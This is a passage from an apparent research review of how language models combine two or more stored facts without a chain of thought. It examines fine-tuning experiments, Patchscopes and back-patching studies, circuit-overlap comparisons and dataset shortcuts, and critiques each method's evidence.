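Removing every MLP layer left the model's accuracy almost unchanged. By contrast, MLPs seem to do much of the recall when a model answers questions about stored facts. With invented facts, the model also doesn't need a second copy of any fact, because attention in a later layer can read it from the prompt. A circuit found with these prompts could be entirely correct without including any recall of stored facts.

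Evidence that large models use the same search is less direct. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each, and it then answered well with up to five chains in the prompt. The three-step search would produce this result, but other mechanisms might too. Not all language models are limited to random guessing, since the newer models that Detkov and colleagues tested answered every two-hop question correctly despite many decoy chains in the prompt.

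### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans taught invented facts to the pretrained models Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. They made 693 triplets such as Russ, Hay and Showing, where Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in the city of Showing. For each triplet, they wrote four question-answer pairs. Two covered the single facts, and two covered the two-hop question, with one answered directly and the other with a chain of thought. They used templates to produce 30 paraphrases of each pair.

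For 450 triplets, the training data included all four items, so it contained examples of facts being combined. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and the two-hop questions were used for testing. This gives 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training examples.

The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they could usually combine them when they used a chain of thought. Without one, they performed at chance. For Llama and Qwen, Balesni and colleagues compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss on answers shuffled between questions. The two losses stayed nearly identical throughout training, so the correct answer had become no more likely than a random one.

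They tried two ways to repair this in Llama, which has 32 layers. The first trained the spouse facts into layers 0–12 and the birthplace facts into layers 12–24, so that the model would store them in the right order. The loss improved slightly but stayed close to chance. If the wrong order were the only problem, about half of the questions should have worked even without this change, because randomly placed facts would be in the right order half of the time. The second added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the bridges it was trained on, but not for the test questions.

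### When composition succeeded

Llama performed above chance in three other settings. In one, each training document contained both facts of a triplet. This is weak evidence of reasoning because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, the model can learn to predict the city directly from the first person's name. The co-occurrence filter is meant to exclude this same head–answer association. In another setting, the prompt contained the two facts and ten distracting triplets, so the model could search the text as in the experiments by Guo and colleagues.

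The third setting mixed an invented fact with a natural one. They taught Llama facts about fictional people, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", and asked it who created that language or when it was released. They did this with 17 sets of about 20 invented facts. Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without a chain of thought. Since no document linked the fictional people to the answers, a model that beats guessing here must have combined the two facts.

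However, guessing may explain a good part of the 20%. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) used a nearly identical benchmark of 18 sets and found that Llama 3 8B answered 8% of the two-hop questions correctly before learning any of the invented facts, and 17% afterwards. This 9-point gain is still evidence of composition, but it is smaller than the raw score.

These results match the table of practised and held-out facts quite well. Small models failed completely on the 243 test triplets, which combine two facts that the model has never used in composition. They could handle the mixed setting, where the invented first fact is new but the natural second fact may well have appeared in composed form during pretraining. If this pattern holds, small models should fail when a natural first fact is followed by an invented second fact, but all 17 sets had the invented fact first,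 so they don't test this.

The comparison has limits. For the demonstrated triplets, the training data had only 0.5 composed facts per single fact, while Wang and colleagues reported grokking at ratios of 7.2 and above. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio may have been too low to push the models to learn composition. Each bridge also belonged to only one triplet, so they could not test new combinations of practised facts. We therefore can't tell whether the models just memorised the answers to the 450 demonstrated triplets or learned a two-hop mechanism that failed to transfer.

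Their own hypothesis is that the hidden states for the bridge, "Hay", may be too different in its two roles for one to stand in for the other. A model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, and to use "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born.

### Does fine-tuning put facts in the wrong layers?

Shi develops this idea, arguing that fine-tuning acts near the last layers, where it changes the word the model is about to output, while the second hop reads the bridge from the middle layers onwards. Most of the experiments edit real facts. For example, Shi trained Qwen 2.5 7B on the false statement that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. When Shi then asked for the official language of her country, the model answered "Latvia".

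After ordinary fine-tuning, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled at least 97% of the new facts but scored about 30% on 213 questions of this kind. The unedited models scored 51 to 54% on the same chains with the true facts.

To test whether the bridge was the problem, Shi took the unedited model's hidden state for "Latvia" from the sentence "This is about Latvia" and inserted it into the fine-tuned model at the end of the phrase describing Lipnitskaya's country. In Qwen 2.5, doing this at a middle layer raised accuracy on fill-in versions of the questions from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting the old country or an unrelated entity gave at most 20% in any of the three models. This is good evidence that the second hop still worked and lacked only a usable bridge. In a separate test on unedited models, inserting the bridge helped in early and middle layers but not in late ones.

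Shi then added a penalty to fine-tuning so that the model would produce the missing state itself:

penalty = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and e is the unedited model's state for "Latvia" at the same layer. A second penalty kept other people's countries unchanged. Accuracy on the 213 questions rose to between 62 and 71%. As a control, Shi changed only the target e. Accuracy was only 22–23% when the target was the vector that makes the model output "Latvia", and 25–27% when it was the vector for "Latvia" as an input word. The improvement therefore depended on which state the model was trained to produce, and extra training at that position was not enough.

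The evidence better supports the idea that invented facts are represented in the wrong way than the idea that they are stored in the wrong layers alone. Balesni and colleagues had already forced facts into suitable layers without success, although the facts for both hops were invented. Shi also tested AlphaEdit, an existing method for writing new facts into early MLP layers. It scored 46 to 53% on the 213 questions, which suggests that location matters. But when the edited fact was the second hop, it scored 2 to 12%. AlphaEdit ties the change to the name of the fact's subject, which in the second hop is the bridge, and a two-hop question never names the bridge.

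One result appears to contradict the experiments on small models. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 81 to 89% when the newly taught fact came second, although a held-out second fact should cause failure. I doubt that the models were combining the two facts. Each model had just been trained for 40 rounds on a single fact, and the correct answer was the word it had learned to produce. The models also kept only 26 to 42% of their previously correct answers about the same relation for other subjects, so they may have been giving the new answer to almost any related question.

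Shi's method raised Llama's accuracy from 17% to 49% on the benchmark with fictional people and real entities. The model scored 67% when the question named the real entity, so 49% is not far from the most we could expect. Llama's poor performance after ordinary fine-tuning was therefore largely due to how it had learned the facts.

Shi did not test two invented facts, and the method may not transfer to them. The model already has a useful state for "Latvia", from which it can look up facts. For "Hay", it has at best a state for dried grass, and it must also learn the birthplace in a form that the second hop can use. The chance-level result on the 243 triplets remains unexplained in pretrained models, although a missing second copy seems the most likely reason. Shi's findings come from a single-author preprint, so independent replication would be valuable.

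### What a failure implies about pretrained knowledge

The failure to combine two invented facts matters for real facts too. A model can complete "The capital of Texas is" correctly and still be unable to look up that capital in its later layers, as a two-hop question requires. Asking about each fact separately cannot detect this problem, because the model can answer those questions with its earlier layers.

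Despite this failure, pretrained models may still be able to combine the facts they learned in pretraining. A well-known fact appears in many contexts during pretraining, probably including some where it serves as a second hop, whereas an invented fact may appear in only 30 paraphrases of a single question during fine-tuning. In the mixed experiments, models used some pretrained facts as second hops even when the first fact was new.

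Some pretrained facts may have the same defect as fine-tuned ones. Shi retrained Qwen 2.5 with the new penalty, using only first-hop facts the model had already learned. On two-hop questions whose second relations were not in the retraining data, accuracy rose from 75% to 89%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. The model had already learned both facts behind every question, so some of its original errors came from how it had stored the first fact.

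We should therefore expect composition to vary between real facts, with rare ones behaving more like invented ones. None of these experiments tests this by varying how often a pretrained model has seen a fact used as a second hop. Until someone does, a failure on invented facts is a poor guide to how a model handles famous entities such as Texas, though it may be a better guide to obscure ones.

Chance-level performance is also a practical problem for circuit research, because it leaves no behaviour for a circuit to explain. Small models trained from scratch do contain a complete circuit. Based on that circuit, the bridge entity in larger models should form in the middle layers, before the second lookup. Only tests on real facts in pretrained models can show whether this prediction holds.

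## What do templated questions about real facts show?

Templated questions about real facts can test whether pretrained models contain the kind of circuit that Wang and colleagues found in a small model, with the bridge entity in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. The experimenter writes a sentence pattern, such as "The r2 of the r1 of e1 is", and fills its slots from a database. The model learned the facts during pretraining, so the results don't depend on how fine-tuning stores new ones. The wording stays the same across thousands of questions, and a script can find the position of each entity in every prompt. However, the experimenter loses the main advantage of invented facts, which is knowing what the model has read about the entities.

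### Where the bridge and the answer appear

Biran and colleagues tested six open models released in 2023 and 2024 on their 82,020 Wikidata questions. For each model, they drew two much smaller sets from the questions that passed their deletion filter. The success set contains questions the model answers correctly, and the failure set contains two-hop questions it answers incorrectly even though it recalls both facts. For each type of bridge entity, the success set has up to 100 questions and the failure set has up to 50.

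They then used Patchscopes to search for the bridge at the end of its description and for the answer at the last token of the prompt. The layers in this table are averages of the first layer where the search succeeded:

| Model (number of layers) | Set | Questions | Bridge found | Layer | Answer found | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | success | 388 | 56% | 8.9 | 73% | 16.2 |
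| | failure | 351 | 41% | 9.1 | 47% | 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | success | 554 | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 |
| | failure | 413 | 48% | 7.4 | 33% | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | success | 379 | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| | failure | 371 | 46% | 11.9 | 40% | 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | success | 656 | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| | failure | 595 | 57% | 29.2 | 50% | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | success | 173 | 75% | 5.4 | 80% | 14.1 |
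| | failure | 202 | 78% | 4.9 | 65% | 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | success | 172 | 73% | 5.0 | 77% | 13.5 |
| | failure | 372 | 61% | 6.3 | 52% | 17.2 |

In every model, the bridge appears earlier on average than the answer, as expected from the small-model circuit. The final step, at the last token, also looks like a fact lookup. In all six success sets, the predicted word ranked first more often in the output of an MLP than in the output of an attention layer (69% against 29% in LLaMA 2 13B, for instance).

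Biran and colleagues used a lenient search for the bridge. They inserted the hidden state from each layer into every layer of the second prompt, generated three continuations each time, and counted a success if any of the three contained the bridge. For a 32-layer model, that is about 3,000 continuations per question at each position. A good control would be to search the same continuations for a different question's bridge, to measure how often an entity appears by chance.

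The averages also cover different questions, because each includes only the cases where the search succeeded. They therefore don't show that the bridge came before the answer on any particular question. The bridge could be decodable at the last token too, in 34 to 75% of the success cases. In three of the six models, the answer appeared at the last token earlier on average than the bridge. In LLaMA 3 70B, for example, the answer appeared at layer 30.7 and the bridge at layer 35.2. We should expect the reverse if the second lookup starts from a bridge that has arrived at the last token. The different samples might explain this, or some answers might reach the last token by another route. Comparing the layers question by question would help to decide between these explanations.

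The title "Hopping Too Late" refers to an explanation for the failures, that the model finds the bridge too late for the remaining layers to look up the second fact. The timing alone gives this only modest support. The bridge appeared later in the failure set in four models, but only by three layers in LLaMA 3 8B and by about two or less in the other three. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in the failure set.

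### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by giving the model extra layers, using a method they call back-patching:

1. Run the prompt and save the hidden state at one position in a later layer, say layer 20.
2. Run the same prompt again, and insert the saved state at the same position in an earlier layer, say layer 8.
3. Let the model continue from there, so that it processes the state with layers 9 to 20 a second time.
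4. Check whether it now gives the correct answer.

They repeated this for the available pairs of layers and counted a question as repaired if at least one pair worked. Back-patching at the end of the bridge's description repaired between 32% (LLaMA 2 13B) and 66% (Pythia 6.9B) of the failure set. At the last token, it repaired between 36% and 62%.

The 66% is not the accuracy that back-patching would give in practice, since the best pair can differ for every question and nobody knows it without checking the answer. A 32-layer model has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs. If each pair independently had a probability p of producing the right answer by luck, the chance that at least one of n pairs would do so is:

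1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at only 0.2% and n at 496, this comes to 63%. The real chance is probably much lower, because patches between neighbouring layers have similar effects and so are far from independent. Still, the calculation shows that a high repair rate needs a baseline. Experimenters could count how often some pair of layers produces a particular wrong answer of the same type, such as another musician's spouse. They could also choose one pair using half of the questions and test it on the other half. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching is not yet a practical way to answer questions.

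In LLaMA 2 13B, back-patching at the last token worked most often when it moved a state from an upper layer to a lower one. We should expect this if the lower layers hold facts that the upper layers lack. But moving a state far down also gives the model more layers for any computation, including a direct lookup that had nearly succeeded. Repeating the experiment on single-fact questions that the model gets wrong would show how much of the benefit is specific to two-hop questions.

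Back-patching also kept 100% of the success set correct, but this figure is barely informative because only one of the many pairs had to preserve each answer.

### Tasks with and without a visible intermediate value

Biran and colleagues' templates name both relations, which may encourage the model to take the two steps one after the other. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, leave the relations out and give the model ten examples of inputs with their outputs, followed by a new input. In one task, the examples pair films with the years their directors were born, and the model has to infer this relation to give the year for a new film. They write the task as y = g(f(x)), where x is the film, f(x) the director and y the year.

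They built 18 tasks, some from facts in Wikidata and the film database IMDb, and others from word meanings, arithmetic, spelling and colours. They chose well-known entities and left out landmarks and parks in their country's capital, such as the Eiffel Tower in Paris. They did not check whether the inputs and answers appear together in training text.

Many models could do both steps separately but not together. On four of the tasks, Llama 3 1B failed on 72% of the questions for which it could do each step, and the 405B version still failed on 39%. To study the mechanism, Khandelwal and Pavlick used questions that Llama 3 3B answered correctly, from the 12 tasks with at least ten such questions. They applied the logit lens at every layer and at each position from the input to the end of the prompt, and scored the intermediate value by its reciprocal rank:

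reciprocal rank = 1 / rank of the value's first token

The score is 1 if the token ranks first and 0.1 if it ranks tenth. They kept the highest score for each question. For tasks whose steps the model can do in either order, such as finding a word's antonym and translating it, they looked for both possible intermediate values.

| Task | Example | Intermediate value |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym, then Spanish | bogus → authentic → auténtico | visible in nearly every question |
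| Film's director, then birth year | Cape Fear → Martin Scorsese → 1942 | visible in almost none |
| Add 100, then double | 922 → 1022 → 2044 | scores spread across the range |

The distribution of scores across all 12 tasks had two peaks. For 82% of questions, the score was either below 0.1, meaning the value never reached the top ten, or at least 0.5, meaning it ranked first or second somewhere. Four other models had similar distributions. The model was not much more accurate on tasks where the value was visible (r² = 0.22 across tasks), so both kinds of processing seem able to produce correct answers.

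Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for an explanation in the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at its input and output. For each task, they fitted a single vector v to 100 examples so that

input embedding of x + v ≈ output embedding of y

They then measured how well this sum pointed towards the right answer on other examples. If one fixed shift takes every film close to its director's birth year, the model may not need to compute the director. The intermediate value was less visible in tasks where the fit was better, and the quality of the fit accounted for about 65% of the variation in visibility between tasks (r² = 0.65).

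This correlation rests on only 12 tasks, and three of them are the same antonym task with Spanish, German or French as the second step, so there are fewer than 12 independent observations. The r² also fell to 0.30 when Khandelwal and Pavlick replaced the logit lens with a form of Patchscopes. The good fit on some tasks may also have a simpler explanation. The answers in a birth-year task are all similar numbers, so one shift could land near most of them without capturing anything about the films. But the r² for the other four models was between 0.61 and 0.75, so the pattern is not limited to Llama 3 3B.

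A causal test gave the best evidence that some of the visible values affect the model's answer. The experimenters saved a state from one task and inserted it into another with the same first step but a different second step. For example, they could run "philosophical" through the German antonym task, save the state where "practical" is visible, and insert it into the Spanish task for "bogus". If the state carries "practical" and the model uses it, the Spanish word for "practical" should become more likely. Averaged over many inputs, the score of the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95, while the Spanish translation of the inserted antonym gained 0.20 and its German translation gained 0.24. The Spanish gain is expected if the model composes the two steps. The German gain suggests that the state also carried the request for German, or the finished German answer. Effects were smaller in the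 tasks about companies' chief executives and headquarters, but within those tasks they were larger for questions with a visible intermediate value than for questions without one.

### What a missing signal can mean

The logit lens can miss a value that the model has computed, so its results do not show that the model answers every film question by direct lookup. A middle layer may represent a director's name in a form that later layers can use but that the output matrix does not map to the right tokens. Biran and colleagues found cases like this in early layers, where Patchscopes could recover the bridge although it was not among the logit lens's top tokens. Patchscopes might have added some of this information itself, so neither method is conclusive.

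The answers provide a rough estimate of how often a decoder misses information that is present. In the success sets, the model output the answer, so the last token must have carried it by the final layer. Patchscopes still failed to find it in 14 to 29% of cases, even with thousands of attempts per question. The miss rate for bridges could be higher, because the model never has to prepare a bridge for output.

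Decoding an intermediate value can also mislead. When Khandelwal and Pavlick looked at each task separately, they often found the value on questions that the model got wrong. For the film task, a stronger test would be to change only the model's internal representation of the director and check whether the answer changes to the new director's birth year.

### Why averaging can produce a circuit that no question uses

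A dataset that mixes the two kinds of processing is a serious problem for circuit searches. Suppose the model answers half of the film questions by finding the director first, and the other half by going directly from the film to the year. With made-up importance scores, the average looks like this:

| Connection | Questions answered through the director | Questions answered directly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
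| Film to director | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Director to birth year | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Film to birth year | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Request for a year to output | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the search keeps every connection above 0.3, it returns all four, and the circuit appears to find the year twice, although the model doesn't do this for any question. If the search keeps only connections above 0.45, the circuit contains the request for a year but no lookup. Measuring faithfulness would not reveal the problem with the larger circuit, since that circuit contains everything the model needs for either half of the questions.

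Khandelwal and Pavlick's averages show how this can happen. Over all the questions that Llama 3 3B answered correctly, the intermediate value had a clear peak between the input and the answer. On its own, this average suggests that the model generally computes the intermediate value, but the value was visible in almost none of the film questions. The peak was much weaker over the questions the model got wrong, but this may not explain the failures, because the difference mostly disappeared within individual tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick attribute it to the different mix of tasks in the two groups.

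Searching for circuits in each composition type separately helps when nearly all questions of that type behave alike, as in the film and antonym tasks. It would not be enough for the task of adding 100 and doubling, where the scores vary from question to question. For that task, an experimenter would need to find circuits for individual questions or first sort the questions by mechanism, which is imperfect.

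### Comparing single-hop and two-hop circuits

If composition needs special components, a two-hop circuit should contain parts that are missing from the single-hop ones. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024), by Yao, Zhang and colleagues, compares the circuits in GPT-2 and TinyLLaMA, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They found a circuit by setting one connection at a time to zero and measuring the effect on the correct answer:

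S(edge) = log P(answer, full model) − log P(answer, without the edge)

They removed the edge if the loss was below a small threshold. They then found circuits for two-hop and single-hop questions, and measured how much of each single-hop circuit reappeared in the two-hop one. They also included a third kind of question that merges both relations into one, such as "mother tongue", which roughly combines "hometown" and "language".

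| Single-hop circuit | Nodes that reappear | Edges that reappear |
|---|---|---|
| First hop | 83% | 63% |
| Second hop | 70% | 45% |
| Both hops merged into one relation | 71% | 49% |

They conclude that the model reuses much of its single-hop circuitry, especially the heads that move information about the subject to the last token. The figures fit this conclusion, but they give little evidence of how many new parts the two-hop circuit has, because the percentage is a share of the single-hop circuit. If a first-hop circuit has 60 nodes and 50 of them reappear, the percentage is 83% whether the two-hop circuit has 55 nodes in total or 200.

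The node overlap between the second-hop and two-hop circuits is about 70%, which is no higher than the overlap Yao, Zhang and colleagues found between the circuit for a relation linking superheroes to the people behind them and the circuit for its reverse. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives a reason to expect high overlap between almost any two tasks. It found 17 components shared across task circuits in Llama 3.2 3B. Fourteen were whole MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text. Circuits found by zeroing connections are likely to include such general components, since the model needs them for any sensible answer.

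The circuit for the merged relation overlaps with the two-hop circuit about as much as the second-hop circuit does, in both nodes and edges. The comparison therefore can't show whether the model takes two steps or treats "the language of the hometown of" as one relation.

### Answers that survive without the first relation

Yao, Zhang and colleagues also removed the first-hop text from some two-hop prompts, leaving only the subject and the second relation. This would shorten "The official currency of the home country of Thierry Mugler is" to "The official currency of Thierry Mugler is". GPT-2 and TinyLLaMA could still give the right answer, though the effect was much weaker in a model trained to follow instructions. *Layer-Order Inversion* later described this as removing first-hop knowledge and cited it as a challenge to circuits that find one fact after another. But the edit removed only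 words from the prompt, so the model could still have filled in the missing relation and taken both steps.

In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in LLaMA 3 8B Instruct. They selected questions that the deletion filter would discard as shortcuts because the model could answer them without the first relation. They then edited the first fact inside the model, for instance by placing the Eiffel Tower in another country, and asked the full two-hop question. A model with a direct association between the tower and Paris should keep answering "Paris". In about 65% of cases, the model instead gave the answer that follows from the edited fact.

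Many of these supposed shortcuts therefore seem to depend on the bridge. The remaining 35% could be real shortcuts or edits that did not take full effect. The 65% is surprisingly high, because this model answered only about 10% of questions correctly after edits with the same method, AlphaEdit, on MQuAKE, a benchmark of edited facts with two- to four-hop questions. The two sets of questions differ. A replication that also reports how often the model kept its old answer would make the result more convincing.

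### New components, or a new use of existing ones?

CaKE stands for Circuit-aware Knowledge Editing, a method for teaching models facts that they can use in further reasoning. To design it, Yao, Fang and colleagues reused Biran and colleagues' questions and divided the failures more finely. All the questions are ones where the model knows both facts:

- **Correct:** the model also answers the two-hop question.
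- **Inconsistent:** it fails, but succeeds on another question with the same bridge and second relation.
- **Incorrect:** it fails on every question with that bridge and second relation.

The inconsistent group is especially useful because the model has shown that it can do the second hop within a two-hop question. The percentages show how often Patchscopes found each item:

| Item and position | LLaMA 3 8B: correct | inconsistent | incorrect | Qwen 2.5 7B: correct | inconsistent | incorrect |
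|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, end of description | 63% | 75% | 49% | 71% | 74% | 47% |
| Bridge, last token | 68% | 60% | 18% | 53% | 64% | 19% |
| Second relation, last token | 67% | 49% | 28% | 76% | 75% | 45% |
| Answer, last token | 57% | 23% | 18% | 71% | 39% | 25% |

In the incorrect group, the bridge often forms at the end of its description but rarely appears at the last token, so the main problem seems to be moving it there. In the inconsistent group, the bridge usually reaches the last token, but the second lookup still fails. Yao, Fang and colleagues suggest that the bridge's signal is too weak. Their interventions fit this division. Copying the state from the end of the description to the last token usually worked better for the incorrect group, while back-patching worked better for the inconsistent one.

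These results also suggest that models don't fail only because they lack a second copy of the needed fact in their later layers. If that were the only problem, the bridge should reach the last token as usual and the lookup should then fail. This is not the typical pattern in the incorrect group, where a missing copy would be most likely.

To test the second hop alone, they replaced the bridge's representation at the last token. In a question about the currency of the Eiffel Tower's country, they replaced France's representation with China's and expected the answer "Renminbi". This worked in 85% of cases for LLaMA and 97% for Qwen. Replacing the second relation, for example "official currency" with "capital", worked in only about 55% of cases. The later layers can look up a fact about an entity represented at this position, but this doesn't show that they usually do so.

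Editing a model's facts gives separate evidence about the order of the lookups, without relying on decoding hidden states. ROME writes a new fact into an early layer, and WISE writes it into later ones. After ROME edits, LLaMA answered 17% of two-hop questions correctly when the edited fact was the first hop and 8% when it was the second. After WISE edits, the figures were 50% for the first hop and 67% for the second. Qwen showed the same pattern. These results are good evidence that the models look up the first fact in early layers and the second in later ones.

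*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) comes closest to reporting new components. It found that multi-hop questions engage additional parts of the middle and later layers compared with direct recall. In 100 test cases, the heads that mainly restored the bridge tended to come earlier than those that mainly restored the answer, and many heads did both. But a two-hop question delays the second lookup, so it should involve later layers even if the model has no components reserved for composition. The additional parts would be evidence of such components only if they were inactive or had no effect on single-fact questions of the same length.

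The evidence suggests that models answer multi-hop questions by using existing components in a new way, and the most likely addition is a route that carries the bridge to the last token. The repairs and the patterns of failure support this more strongly than the overlap between circuits does. Some attention heads may still serve only this route. None of these experiments tests this by disabling the heads that carry the bridge and checking whether ordinary fact lookup still works.

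## Do the findings hold for natural wording and longer chains?

Most of the evidence on stored facts so far comes from two-hop prompts that follow a fixed sentence pattern. A circuit found with such prompts might work only for that pattern, or only for chains of two facts. Naturally worded questions and longer chains can test both possibilities, but a question written to be multi-hop may need only one lookup.

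### Questions that need only one sentence

HotpotQA and WikiHop are question-answering datasets from 2018 in which a model reads several Wikipedia passages and is supposed to combine them. Crowdworkers wrote most of HotpotQA's 113,000 questions in ordinary English. WikiHop has over 40,000 questions, each of which gives only an entity and a relation. Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested whether a model has to combine anything. They trained models to score each sentence separately, without information from any other sentence, and counted how often the top-scoring sentence contained the answer:

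| Dataset | Random sentence | Best model that scores sentences separately |
|---|---|---|
| WikiHop | 6.5% | 66.1% |
| HotpotQA | 5.4% | 57.2% |
| SQuAD (few multi-hop questions) | 22.1% | 88.0% |

These models can't carry an entity from one sentence to another, yet they found the right sentence for more than half of the questions in both multi-hop datasets. For example, one HotpotQA question asks which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office in. One passage links the family to The Oberoi Group. Another contains the sentence "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", which repeats so many words from the question that a model can select it without using the first passage.

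The percentages overstate how many questions such a model could answer, because finding the right sentence is easier than picking the answer out of it. WikiHop's list of possible answers is a further weakness. A model given only the question and this list chose correctly 59.7% of the time, while three published systems that were also given the passages scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. In one question about a person's employer, only one option was an organisation that could employ him.

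Ho, Nguyen and colleagues tried to prevent this when they built 2WikiMultiHopQA, the dataset from which Sakarvadia and colleagues later generated their prompt pairs (*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, 2020). Ho and colleagues wrote question templates by hand, filled them with facts from Wikidata and stored those facts with each question. They also required the passage about the head entity to mention the bridge but not the answer, and the passage about the bridge to mention the answer.

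These conditions make the second passage necessary, but they don't stop it from sharing words with the question, so the Oberoi question could meet them too. A single-hop model did score 8.7 points lower on the new dataset than on HotpotQA, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. However, when Ho and colleagues ran a single-hop model on the whole dataset, it solved 154,878 of the 192,606 questions, or about 80%. They put all of these into the training data and built the development and test sets only from questions the model had failed. Much of the protection against single-hop solutions in those sets therefore comes from this filter rather than the templates.

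Only about half of the questions (94,457) are chains of two facts. The others compare entities, for example by asking which of two people was born first. Among the chains, 7,478 express both relations in a single word or phrase, such as "maternal grandfather" for a mother's father. These questions sound natural, but a model can learn who someone's grandfather was as a single fact, so a correct answer is little evidence that the model looked up two facts.

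### Reading facts and recalling them

The conditions on passages apply only to text given to the model with the question. In most research on latent reasoning, the prompt contains only the question, and the model has to recall the facts. Keeping the answer out of one passage then offers no protection, because the model may have been pretrained on another document that contains both the head entity and the answer.

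The word-overlap shortcut also changes without the passage about The Oberoi Group, because the model has no sentence to match against the question and has to retrieve Delhi from its weights. We therefore can't use Chen and Durrett's percentages to estimate how often models use shortcuts when they recall facts. Their test without passages is more relevant, since a model can also guess from the question when it has no passage.

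The mechanism may also differ, because a model can chain facts in its prompt by searching the text with attention, without recalling anything, as Guo and colleagues found with invented facts. An experimenter looking for a circuit that recalls stored facts can use questions from HotpotQA or 2WikiMultiHopQA, but has to remove the passages, check that the model knows each fact and apply the shortcut filters again. Some questions will still be unsuitable. In the Oberoi question, the head and the bridge both contain "Oberoi", so finding that name in a hidden state would not show which one the model had represented.

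### When the answer appears before the bridge

MQuAKE, the benchmark of edited facts with two- to four-hop questions, is better suited to this purpose, because researchers can also use its questions on an unedited model. The questions come in several wordings, and each one lists the facts in its chain. *Layer-Order Inversion* used them to study GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B. The table counts the questions for which a model knew every single fact:

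| Model | Hops | Multi-hop answer correct | Multi-hop answer wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 2 | 233 | 298 | 44% |
| | 3 | 133 | 366 | 27% |
| | 4 | 42 | 178 | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 420 | 59% |
| | 3 | 330 | 477 | 41% |
| | 4 | 275 | 397 | 41% |

A four-hop chain has five entities: the head e1, three bridges e2, e3 and e4, and the answer e5. If the model follows the chain in order, e2 should form before e5. To test this, the experimenters applied Patchscopes to the correctly answered questions at the last token of the head entity and the last token of the question. They recorded the first layer at which each entity appeared, and averaged over the questions where it did:

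| Model | Hops | First bridge, at the head entity | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge appeared before the answer on average in both models, as it does with templates. On four-hop questions, the answer appeared 1.4 layers before the first bridge in Llama 3, but 4.1 layers after it in GPT-J. The study calls the reversed order layer-order inversion and concludes that the step-by-step circuits proposed for two-hop questions don't generalise to longer chains.

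It proposes instead that early MLP layers recall several entities of the chain at once, with varying strength, and that attention in later layers picks out the answer. In this account, the probability of the answer is a sum over different routes:

P(answer) = Σ P(route) × P(answer | route)

One route follows the chain hop by hop, and another goes directly from the question to the answer. Having both routes would fit Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Claude uses a shortcut alongside its two-step reasoning about Dallas. But the entities could appear in any order under this account, so their order alone can't confirm it.

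### How strong is the evidence for inversion?

The averages hide a lot of variation between questions. For Llama 3, the study also compared the two layers question by question, using only questions where both entities were decodable:

| Hops | Questions compared | Answer appeared before first bridge | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% | 31.5–43.3% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% | 38.9–53.1% |
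| 4 | 116 | 69.8% | 61.0–77.4% |

The inversion is therefore common on two-hop questions too, although it doesn't show up in the average. It occurred on 96 two-hop questions and 81 four-hop ones. Inversion does seem to be proportionally more frequent on four-hop questions, since the confidence intervals for the two lengths don't overlap, but the comparison leaves out more than half of the correctly answered questions at both lengths.

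Part of this increase could come from studying only correct answers. In a made-up example, a model takes the hop-by-hop route on 80% of questions and the direct route on 20%, whatever the length of the chain. Each hop succeeds 70% of the time, and the direct route succeeds half of the time. The correct answers then divide as follows:

| Hops | Correct by following the chain | Correct by the direct route | Direct route's share of correct answers |
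|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 × 0.7² = 39% | 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.8 × 0.7⁴ = 19% | 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% | 34% |

The direct route becomes more common among correct answers only because long chains fail more often. This matters for the MQuAKE results because the experimenters checked that the models knew the facts but did not filter out shortcuts. Deleting the head entity or the first relation from the four-hop questions would show how many early answers are guesses.

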